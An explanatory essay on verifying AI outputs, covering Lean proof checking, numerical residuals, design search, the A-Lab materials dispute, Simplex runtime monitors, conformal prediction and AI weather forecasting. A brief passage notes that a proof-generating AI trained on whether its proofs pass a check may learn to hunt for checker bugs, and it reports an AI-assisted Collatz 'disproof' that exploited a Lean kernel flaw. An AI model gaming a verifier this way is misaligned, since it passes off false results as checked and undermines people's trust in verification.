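Checking helps most when it takes much less work than finding the answer, and the strongest checks are for mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that a computer can check it. A small part of Lean, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the steps. A network may have found the proof in a way nobody understands, but the case for the theorem doesn't rest on how the network found it. (This is different from proving something about the network itself, which stays as opaque as before.)

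In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that every method of solving 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Lance Fortnow describes the new algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent in its running time grows roughly like n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below cn for any such c. OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own paper, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Fortnow had not checked the argument himself but already considered the hypothesis refuted.

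The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a kernel bug, as the Lean developers explain in an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report on 28 July. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any statement accepted, even a false one. Less than a week earlier, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, found by Patrick Hulin with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

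A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the bug that Kumar found but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker protects well against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to hit a flaw in each program. It protects less well against an author who looks for flaws, and an AI system trained on whether its proofs pass the check may learn to look for them.

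Engineers can check many numerical answers almost as cheaply. A simulation of a loaded structure often comes down to a system of equations Ax = b, where A describes the stiffness of the structure, b the loads, and x the unknown displacements. With n unknowns, solving the system by elimination takes about n³/3 multiplications. To check a proposed solution x̂, an engineer only has to calculate the residual

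r = b − Ax̂

which takes about n² multiplications. For 10,000 unknowns, that is about 3,300 times less work. The residual is the part of the load that the proposed displacements fail to balance.

A zero residual means that x̂ solves the equations exactly. A small residual is harder to interpret. Take the equations

x₁ + x₂ = 2

x₁ + 1.0001x₂ = 2.0001

whose solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1. If a network proposes x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the left-hand sides both come to 2. The first equation balances and the second is off by only 0.0001, yet each unknown is wrong by 100 percent. A standard bound accounts for this:

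‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ ≤ κ(A) · ‖r‖/‖b‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and the condition number κ(A) measures how strongly the system can magnify a relative error. In the example, the relative residual is about 0.000035 and the condition number is about 40,000, so the bound allows a relative error of up to 140 percent. An engineer who calculates both numbers will know that the small residual doesn't show that the solution is accurate.

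Engineers can also pass the network's answer to an ordinary iterative solver as a first guess. Jakeman and colleagues list this use, along with networks that predict preconditioners, which transform the equations so that the solver needs fewer steps. A bad first guess makes the solver take longer but doesn't make its final answer less accurate. Suppose each step cuts the error to a tenth, and the engineer needs an error of one part in 100 million. The solver takes eight steps if it starts from an error of 100 percent. A guess within 0.1 percent of the answer saves three steps, and a guess off by a hundred times the size of the answer adds two.

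Nonlinear equations need more care because they can have several solutions. A bar squeezed from both ends may buckle to the left or to the right, and the solver's first guess can determine which solution it finds. The forces balance in both solutions, so a residual check can't show which way a real bar will buckle.

### Designs, materials and proteins

Checking a design takes longer and establishes less. Suppose engineers want the lightest bracket that sags no more than 5 millimetres. A network can estimate the sag of 10,000 designs in a couple of minutes, while a validated simulation takes an hour per design. The engineers use the network to pick the 20 most promising designs and simulate only those, which takes 20 hours. Simulating all 10,000 would take more than a year.

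They can't skip the simulation, even if the network is accurate on average, because the search tends to select designs whose sag the network underestimates. Suppose all 10,000 designs really sag 5.2 millimetres, and the network's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres. About 2.3 percent of the estimates will fall below 5 millimetres by chance, so the search will select around 230 designs that are all too weak and that the simulation would reject.

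This check has two gaps. The engineers have validated the simulation only within some domain of use, and a search for ever lighter brackets tends to produce designs outside it. They also simulate only the designs the network proposes, so they won't find out if it wrongly rejected the best design.

For a new material or protein, the final check is an experiment. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with mathematics, where researchers can have a computer generate huge numbers of candidates and verify each with negligible effort. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. For example, a laboratory may confirm that a designed protein binds to its target in a dish without establishing that it will be safe or effective in a patient.

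### EASA's principle for tools

Aviation authorities may require an organisation to qualify a software tool, which means showing that the tool itself is dependable enough for its job. In a discussion paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed that AI-based tools may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

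Requiring that an output be checked both fully and independently rules out many checks. Suppose a tool searches photographs of an aircraft's skin and lists the cracks it finds. An inspector can quickly confirm every crack on the list, but to check that the tool missed none, the inspector has to look at all the photographs, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A second network could do the checking, but it may miss the same cracks, especially if both networks were trained on the same photographs.

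### Checking the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker can mislead people if they give it the wrong statement to check. Suppose an engineer wants to prove in Lean that a battery's charge minus the energy drawn from it never falls below zero, and enters both quantities as natural numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement is therefore true for every battery, however small, and Lean will accept a short proof of it even if the battery would run out.

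In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, William Gasarch discusses the recent AI proofs and worries less about bugs in Lean than about people or AI systems translating a theorem wrongly, so that Lean verifies a different one. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which is usually feasible because the statement and its definitions are much shorter than the proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider made this comparison for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that, for the weaker bound, the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result.

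Szeider also worked out that the algorithm tries every possibility for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the new method to help. Lean verified that the running time eventually grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed, but it did not check whether the algorithm was useful.

A correct theorem can also come with an incorrect explanation. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked a chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation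 might have assumed the written proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. In one place, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But they argue that mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's intermediate results still have to check them. They also prove that faithful translation of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, though, so an expert can still compare one particular statement with its translation, as Szeider did.

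### The autonomous laboratory

Experiments can fail as checks in both ways at once. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) presented the A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley where robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays. Its targets came from computer predictions of stable compounds. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 new materials out of 58 targets, and two more with human help.

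The A-Lab classified each synthesis as a success or failure without a person checking every sample first. It used each sample's X-ray diffraction pattern, a set of peaks at angles that depend on how the atoms in the crystals are arranged. Machine learning models suggested which compounds could explain the pattern. A program then adjusted a model of those compounds until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. A synthesis counted as successful if the target compound appeared to make up more than half of the product.

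In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 materials and concluded that none was new. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 materials that the A-Lab had classified as full successes.

| Problem | Number of the 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
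| The fit uses a different crystal structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing distinguishes the product from a known compound with the same elements in a less orderly arrangement | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem is easiest to see in a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, one of the two that needed human help. The predicted crystal had magnesium and nickel atoms in separate, regularly repeating positions. That arrangement would produce an additional peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. Chemists have long known a disordered version, in which the two metals share the same positions at random. The distance between repeating units in such a mixture lies between those of pure magnesium oxide (4.214 ångströms) and pure nickel oxide (4.172). The A-Lab's value of 4.203 is about a quarter of the way from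 the first to the second, which fits a disordered mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. The sample therefore had the intended ingredients in the intended proportions, but it was the disordered material chemists already knew.

For some targets, X-rays could not have shown whether the A-Lab had made the intended compound. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that the ordered and disordered versions of one compound give almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues argue that the A-Lab looked only for evidence that its target was present, and that it should also have checked whether known compounds could explain the same pattern.

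Gerbrand Ceder, whose group runs the A-Lab, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. He also conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked their work. The new analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. Szymanski and colleagues removed another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, a case of leakage. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The article's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

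The two sides disagree less than it appears from these numbers. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. By that standard, the automated analysis was right in most cases. But the headlines were about new materials, and the analysis had never tested whether the materials were new. The re-analysis by hand was also the first thorough validation of the automated check, and it came more than two years after the team had published results that depended on that check.

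### Handing over in time

A network that drives a car has to act several times a second, and a command that looks reasonable can still lead to a collision a few seconds later. Engineers therefore use runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks whether the system is staying within safe limits and switches to a simpler backup controller if it isn't. Nobody has to judge whether the network's command is the best one. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s to let operators try new control software on a running system.

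A Simplex system has an advanced controller that engineers don't need to verify, a simple backup controller that they have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The engineers work out the set R of all states from which the backup can keep the system safe. For a car, a state might consist of its speed and its distance from an obstacle. At every check, the monitor calculates which states the system could reach by the next check if the advanced controller gave the worst possible command. If all those states lie in R, the advanced controller stays in control. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while the system is still in R.

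A system that starts in R therefore never leaves R without the backup in control. The argument holds for any advanced controller, including a neural network that behaves erratically. It depends on the sensors, monitor, switch and backup all working, and on a correct model of how the vehicle moves. These are the parts engineers have to verify and validate, which they know how to do for simple components.

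ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269, a practice of this kind for unmanned aircraft, in 2017 and extended it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. The practice calls the untrusted part the complex function and the backup the recovery function. The developer has to define the limits that the aircraft must not cross, show that the monitor will detect an approaching violation early enough, and show that the recovery function can then keep the aircraft within the limits.

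Take a car that a network is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup only knows how to brake, at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes respond after a delay of half a second. The car travels v·t during the delay and v²/(2a) while it brakes:

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The backup must take over by the time the obstacle is 50 metres away. This figure assumes that everything else goes well, and the table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

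| Assumption | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| Constant speed during the delay, dry road, exact sensor | 50 metres |
| The monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds | 52 metres |
| The sensor may overestimate the distance by 3 metres | 53 metres |
| The network accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 54.4 metres |
| Wet road, with braking at 2.5 m/s² | 90 metres |

If the car can't reliably detect a wet road, the threshold must be at least 90 metres to keep it safe in the rain. On dry roads, the backup will then often brake when the network could safely have continued for another 40 metres. Each margin added for conditions the monitor can't detect reliably causes more unnecessary interventions.

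The calculation also assumes that the monitor has the obstacle's position. If that position comes from the same camera network that steers the car, the monitor will miss any obstacle the network misses. It needs a separate source, such as radar, which has its own errors.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks the network's inputs and raises an alarm when they lie outside the domain of use. When the inputs are a few physical quantities, checking the range of each is a good start, but this misses unfamiliar combinations of individually normal values. If technicians in the cantilever laboratory had hung heavy weights mostly on short bars, a heavy weight on a long bar would pass a range check even though the network had been trained on few such cases.

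The Mahalanobis distance catches this by taking correlations into account. For two inputs x and y, each measured in standard deviations from its average and with correlation ρ, its square is

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²)

Suppose length and load have a correlation of −0.9. A long bar with a light load (x = 1.5, y = −1.5) has a distance of about 1.5, while a long bar with a heavy load (x = 1.5, y = 1.5) has a distance of about 6.7. An alarm set at 3 goes off only for the heavy load, although each input is equally far from its average in both cases.

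Pixel-by-pixel differences are a poor measure of how similar two images are, so developers usually measure how unusual the network's internal activations are, or train a second model to estimate how probable an image is. The second approach can fail badly. When researchers at DeepMind trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to those of animals and vehicles.

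When problems are rare, most alarms can also be false. If one image in 10,000 is unsuitable, a monitor that catches 99 percent of unsuitable images and wrongly flags 1 percent of suitable ones will, in a million images, correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and at ten images a second, a false alarm occurs every ten seconds on average. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds, but successive images are similar, so a mistake on one tends to recur on the next. Waiting also lengthens the delay the backup must allow for.

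### Conformal prediction as an alarm

Conformal prediction, which nuclear engineers have tried as a source of error bars, can also tell a monitor when a network is too uncertain to stay in control. The developer again sorts the errors, or other scores, from n calibration cases kept out of training, and for a miss rate of α takes the one at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and 90 percent coverage, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

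The guarantee holds because, if the new case is exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores, ignoring ties. That score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% probability.

Suppose the network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and the 90th smallest error is 2 metres. A conservative monitor would subtract 2 metres from every estimate, so the backup in the braking example would take over when the estimated distance falls to 52 metres. For a network that chooses between labels, the method returns every label whose score is below the threshold. If it returns both "pedestrian" and "post" for an object in the road, the monitor can slow the car down.

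Ninety percent is far too low for emergency braking, and higher coverage needs more data. The rank k can't exceed n, so 99 cases support at most 99 percent coverage. A miss rate of one in a billion needs about a billion calibration cases, which are no easier to obtain than a billion clean trials. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and over driving conditions. With 99 cases, the true coverage of a particular threshold typically varies by about 3 percentage points. If a fifth of the driving is at night, coverage of 90 percent overall could mean 95 percent by day and 70 percent at night.

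The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those used for calibration. Suppose the developer calibrated the distance estimates in clear weather, and fog doubles every error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of 2 metres now covers only about 59 percent of cases. The guarantee depends on a new error being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors, but errors in fog tend to rank near the top. The monitor keeps using the same margin because nothing in the method detects the fog.

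If developers know how the conditions have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Other versions widen the margin after each miss, which restores the intended coverage on average over a long run. But they need the true answer soon after each prediction, and they can't prevent the misses that trigger the wider margin, so they suit forecasting electricity demand much better than keeping a car from hitting a wall.

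### Experience in aircraft and cars

The best flight evidence for automatic takeover comes from a system that protects human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over only when that manoeuvre would barely clear the ground, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

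The designers ranked avoiding collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore takes over late, which keeps false alarms rare but leaves very little margin for errors in the map or the predicted path.

Automatic emergency braking in cars, which monitors the driver and brakes when a collision seems imminent, shows the effects of false alarms on a much larger scale. In 2022 a partnership of carmakers and the US government found that cars with emergency braking and collision warnings struck the vehicle ahead about half as often as comparable cars without them. That year, American regulators opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that the cars had braked hard with nothing in the way. Unnecessary braking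 can itself cause a crash, because a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind.

There is less evidence for systems that guard neural networks. In 2020 Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, with monitors and a backup arranged according to ASTM's practice. The system remained safe despite defects in the network. Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in practice dogfights against a crewed fighter in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time, and the US defence research agency DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. However, the programme had flown only 21 test flights by then, and the backup was two highly trained people rather than a simple controller.

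### Tasks with no safe fallback

Braking works as a backup because a stationary car is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup must be able to fly and eventually land it. Climbing with the wings level is a good response to many problems, but not to an engine failure just after takeoff. A walking robot that stops in mid-stride falls over. In the last seconds of a rocket landing, a simpler controller may be unable to succeed from any state the rocket can still reach.

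If a monitor rejects a sepsis model's output, a doctor must still decide whether to give antibiotics, since withholding treatment is also a medical decision. The fallback is then only as good as the available staff, who may have come to rely on the model. A hospital that had replaced its specialists with the model would no longer have a backup.

Perception is difficult because engineers cannot write a simple, trusted program that recognises pedestrians, although they can write one that brakes. Radar can detect something ahead but cannot reliably distinguish a child from a plastic bag, and a monitor that brakes for both will produce many false alarms.

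Even a good backup limits what the network can contribute, because the monitor allows only states from which the backup could recover. If the network's advantage is that it can fly closer to the ground or drive faster on ice than any simple controller, the monitor will intervene just when the network would have been most useful. Engineers can widen the permitted range by building a more capable backup, but such a backup is more complicated, and they then have to justify trusting it too.

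## Opaque models accepted on their record

For some tasks, people must decide whether to use a model when they cannot fully check its output and have no simpler alternative. Those in favour of using it argue that if the model has been right often enough in the conditions where people use it, nobody needs to know why. This is the strongest argument against requiring interpretability, because doctors and scientists already accept many things on this basis.

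### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that critics of opaque models hold medicine to the standards of structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter, whereas doctors know far less about disease. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works.

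London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early after people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not.

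A doctor's judgement can be opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses often can't say exactly which facts led to the decision, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. London argues that rejecting an opaque model harms patients if the model makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives.

London thinks hospitals should require evidence before they accept a model. He argues that regulators should limit each model to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to find out where the model becomes inaccurate, compare it with usual care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards.

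This also changes how London sees the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. In his view, it correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go without that care. That seems right, but researchers needed a readable model to see the danger. A trial could have revealed it only by sending asthma patients home, where some might have died.

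Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, think the comparison with drugs suggests a useful research strategy but does not guarantee that trials will work equally well for models. They give the example of a model that diagnoses Covid from symptoms. Its accuracy may fall as the virus mutates, and people can anticipate this only if they know which symptoms it relies on. A drug is also chemically the same in every hospital, whereas a network's inputs can change whenever a hospital buys a new scanner. Trial results may therefore go out of date sooner for a model than for a drug.

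### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue more generally, in *Grounds for trust*, that people are justified in believing a computer simulation's result if the simulation tends to give true results. They call this application of reliabilism to simulations computational reliabilism. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

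People still need reasons to think the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures with similar methods, and expert knowledge. They illustrate agreement with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other treated everyone within an area alike. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5 to 10 percent more of the population infected, which is a reason to trust the predicted timing more than the predicted size.

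Most of these grounds are weaker for a neural network. Engineers have no theory of how fast its error should fall, and experts can't inspect its assumptions one by one. Several networks may agree only because they learned the same shortcut from the same data. Trust in a network therefore rests mostly on its record, but Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good record in one domain may be unreliable in another.

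*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning but denies that high accuracy is enough. Two computer scientists had trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted or wanted for crimes from everyone else, and reported an accuracy of about 95 percent. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as evidence that the original network had not merely memorised its data. Durán argues that nobody is justified in judging someone to be a criminal by their face, however accurate the network is. Durán also requires other evidence of reliability, such as sound scientific practice and scrutiny by experts in the field.

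Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, thinks that even real reliability is not enough for trust, because trust requires knowledge, and a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. One example is a network that detected Covid in chest X-rays partly from the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Even if it were usually right, it might have given a different answer had the patient stood differently. High accuracy can also be easy to achieve. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a model that never detects it is right 98 percent of the time.

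A reliabilist can reply that the space above the shoulders matters only if it leads to errors in practice. Whether it does depends on which hospitals and patients are considered.

### The range behind a reliability figure

A neural network that classifies 98 percent of camera images correctly may classify only 60 percent of foggy ones correctly, and the lower figure is the one that matters on a foggy morning. A single judgement belongs to many groups, each with its own success rate, and a reliabilist has to say which rate counts. Conee and Feldman raised this difficulty in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

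Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, shows how much the choice of range matters for AI. In one study he cites, a network recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97 percent of the possible poses, for example mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Models that had predicted product demand accurately failed when the pandemic began and people suddenly bought masks and hand gel. Almost every network is unreliable over all possible inputs, although it may be excellent over the inputs it usually receives.

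Buijsman therefore proposes to measure reliability only over inputs similar to the one in question. People can then still be justified in trusting a network, but somebody has to decide which inputs are similar. With images, similarity may depend on a feature that only the network responds to, such as a hospital's metal marker. So a network's record justifies trust in a new output only if people have reason to think that the new case resembles the recorded ones.

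### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Scientists can avoid much of this difficulty if they don't treat a network's output as a finding. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, distinguishes between using an opaque model to discover a hypothesis and using it to justify one. Opacity matters for justification, but scientists can take a hypothesis from any source if they then support it by other means.

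Duede's first example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic number called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. So there was probably something to find. They then worked out which geometric quantities the predictions depended on most, guessed a formula, found counterexamples, and revised it into a theorem:

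|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here K is any hyperbolic knot, σ is its signature, c is a constant, and the slope, the volume and inj (the injectivity radius) describe its geometry. The mathematicians proved the theorem without relying on the network, so the network's opacity does not affect whether the theorem is true.

In the second example, seismologists trained a network to predict where aftershocks would occur. It reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. They compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all of the variation in its output. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a two-parameter logistic regression. The theory could be improved, as the network's high score indicated, but the score did not show that a network was needed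 or that the stress measures were the right improvement.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that discovery and justification are often intertwined, because a model's past success affects which of its suggestions scientists pursue. A laboratory that tests only the proteins a network recommends is relying on the network to rule out the rest. Still, an experiment wasted on a bad suggestion is less serious than a wrong diagnosis, which may kill a patient. Duede accepts that opacity is a serious problem when people base high-stakes decisions directly on a network's output. Forecasters can't check a hurricane forecast before the storm arrives, so those who use a network have to rely on its record.

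### Weather forecasts

An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer.

Meteorologists can score these forecasts almost immediately. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, checked temperature forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. One day's run, with forecasts at ten lead times from 12 to 120 hours, gives up to 57,780 comparisons. The comparisons are far from independent because nearby stations have similar weather, but a year of them is enough to measure a model's ordinary accuracy precisely.

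The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI model operationally alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. ECMWF reports that the AI model does up to 20 percent better on some measures, according to the Insurance Institute of Canada's *The hurricane AI saw coming* (2026). *How AI Beat the Old Guard* (Sutherland, 2026) describes a New York snowstorm that February which the AI model predicted five days ahead, when the physics-based model showed no storm. A single storm is weak evidence, since advocates of either model could probably find one that favours it.

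In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model to help forecast hurricanes. The center's review of that season, quoted in the Miami Herald (2026), found that the model did slightly better than the official Atlantic forecasts at short range. In the eastern Pacific, the model beat the official forecasts of storms' paths two to five days ahead, according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes*.

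The advantage grew in 2026. By 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths up to 30 percent more accurately than the official forecasts at five days, and their strength about as accurately, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly predicted the Florida Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are about as accurate as earlier two-day ones, which gives people an extra day to prepare.

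The Center now ranks the model among its best tools, but human forecasters still make the official forecast, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). They can compare the model's output with physics-based models and discount it when it looks wrong. The AI model's record also depends on a physics-based model, which helps produce its starting point. Most such models start from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere (South Florida Sun Sentinel, 2026), which ECMWF makes by combining observations with its physics-based model.

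### Weather more extreme than the training data

A good average score may hide poor forecasts of the rare events that do the most damage. In 2025 Qiang Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on data with all Category 3 to 5 hurricanes and typhoons removed. The model could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, but it forecast ordinary weather about as well as a version trained on all the data, so daily scores would not have revealed the weakness. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

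In 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record temperatures and winds around the world. They found the AI models underestimated how often records occurred and how extreme they were, especially for heat. Wessel and colleagues, who describe this study, think much of the difference comes from comparing two kinds of forecast.

Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 40 degrees, and the local record is 39. A model trained to minimise its squared error will predict 38, because the expected squared error is then 4, compared with 8 for either 36 or 40. It will therefore not predict a record, despite the 50 percent chance of one. Each run of a physics-based model follows one possible course of the weather, so about half of the runs will predict a record. The first model may contain just as much information, but it reports only an average.

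Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of 50 or more forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two newer AI models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for every land area in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for that place, month and hour.

| Forecast | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in predicting records three days ahead |
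|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 39 to 45 percent | (baseline) |
| The same, statistically corrected | 9 to 16 percent | 14 percent |
| GenCast | 11 to 21 percent | 21 percent |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9 to 17 percent | 24 percent |

The last column uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). With a simple statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but the AI models still gave better probabilities.

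These results depend partly on which temperature data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational temperature estimates. When they used ERA5, another reconstruction of past weather, the AI models lost most of their advantage and sometimes did worse than the physics-based ensemble. The two datasets contained about 796,000 and 623,000 records, but shared only 317,000. The AI models did better again when checked against weather station measurements, though by a smaller margin. Their hottest forecast was still too low for 50 to 52 percent of station records, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble.

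*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for older AI models that give a single forecast. It measured how accurate each model's forecasts could be after the best possible conversion into probabilities. GraphCast, another DeepMind model, beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast for every type of record the paper examined.

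For record heat up to five days ahead, the newer models have caught up with the physics-based ensemble and probably overtaken it. It is not yet known whether they have done the same for storms stronger than any in their training data. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature in a single year, and they say their results do not rule out problems with extrapolation. In 2025, one model forecast Hurricane Melissa, the strongest storm ever to hit Jamaica, exactly right, according to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), and Google DeepMind says its model gave accurate early forecasts. But Melissa doesn't settle the question, because even stronger storms, such as Hurricane Patricia in 2015, had already occurred elsewhere.

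### A randomised trial of breast screening

Doctors can't build up a record in breast screening as quickly as forecasters can, because they may not find out for two years that they missed a cancer, while forecasters learn within days whether they were right. Researchers in Sweden instead ran the kind of trial that London recommends. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022.

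In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the AI group, one or two radiologists read each mammogram, depending on the risk score the software gave it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
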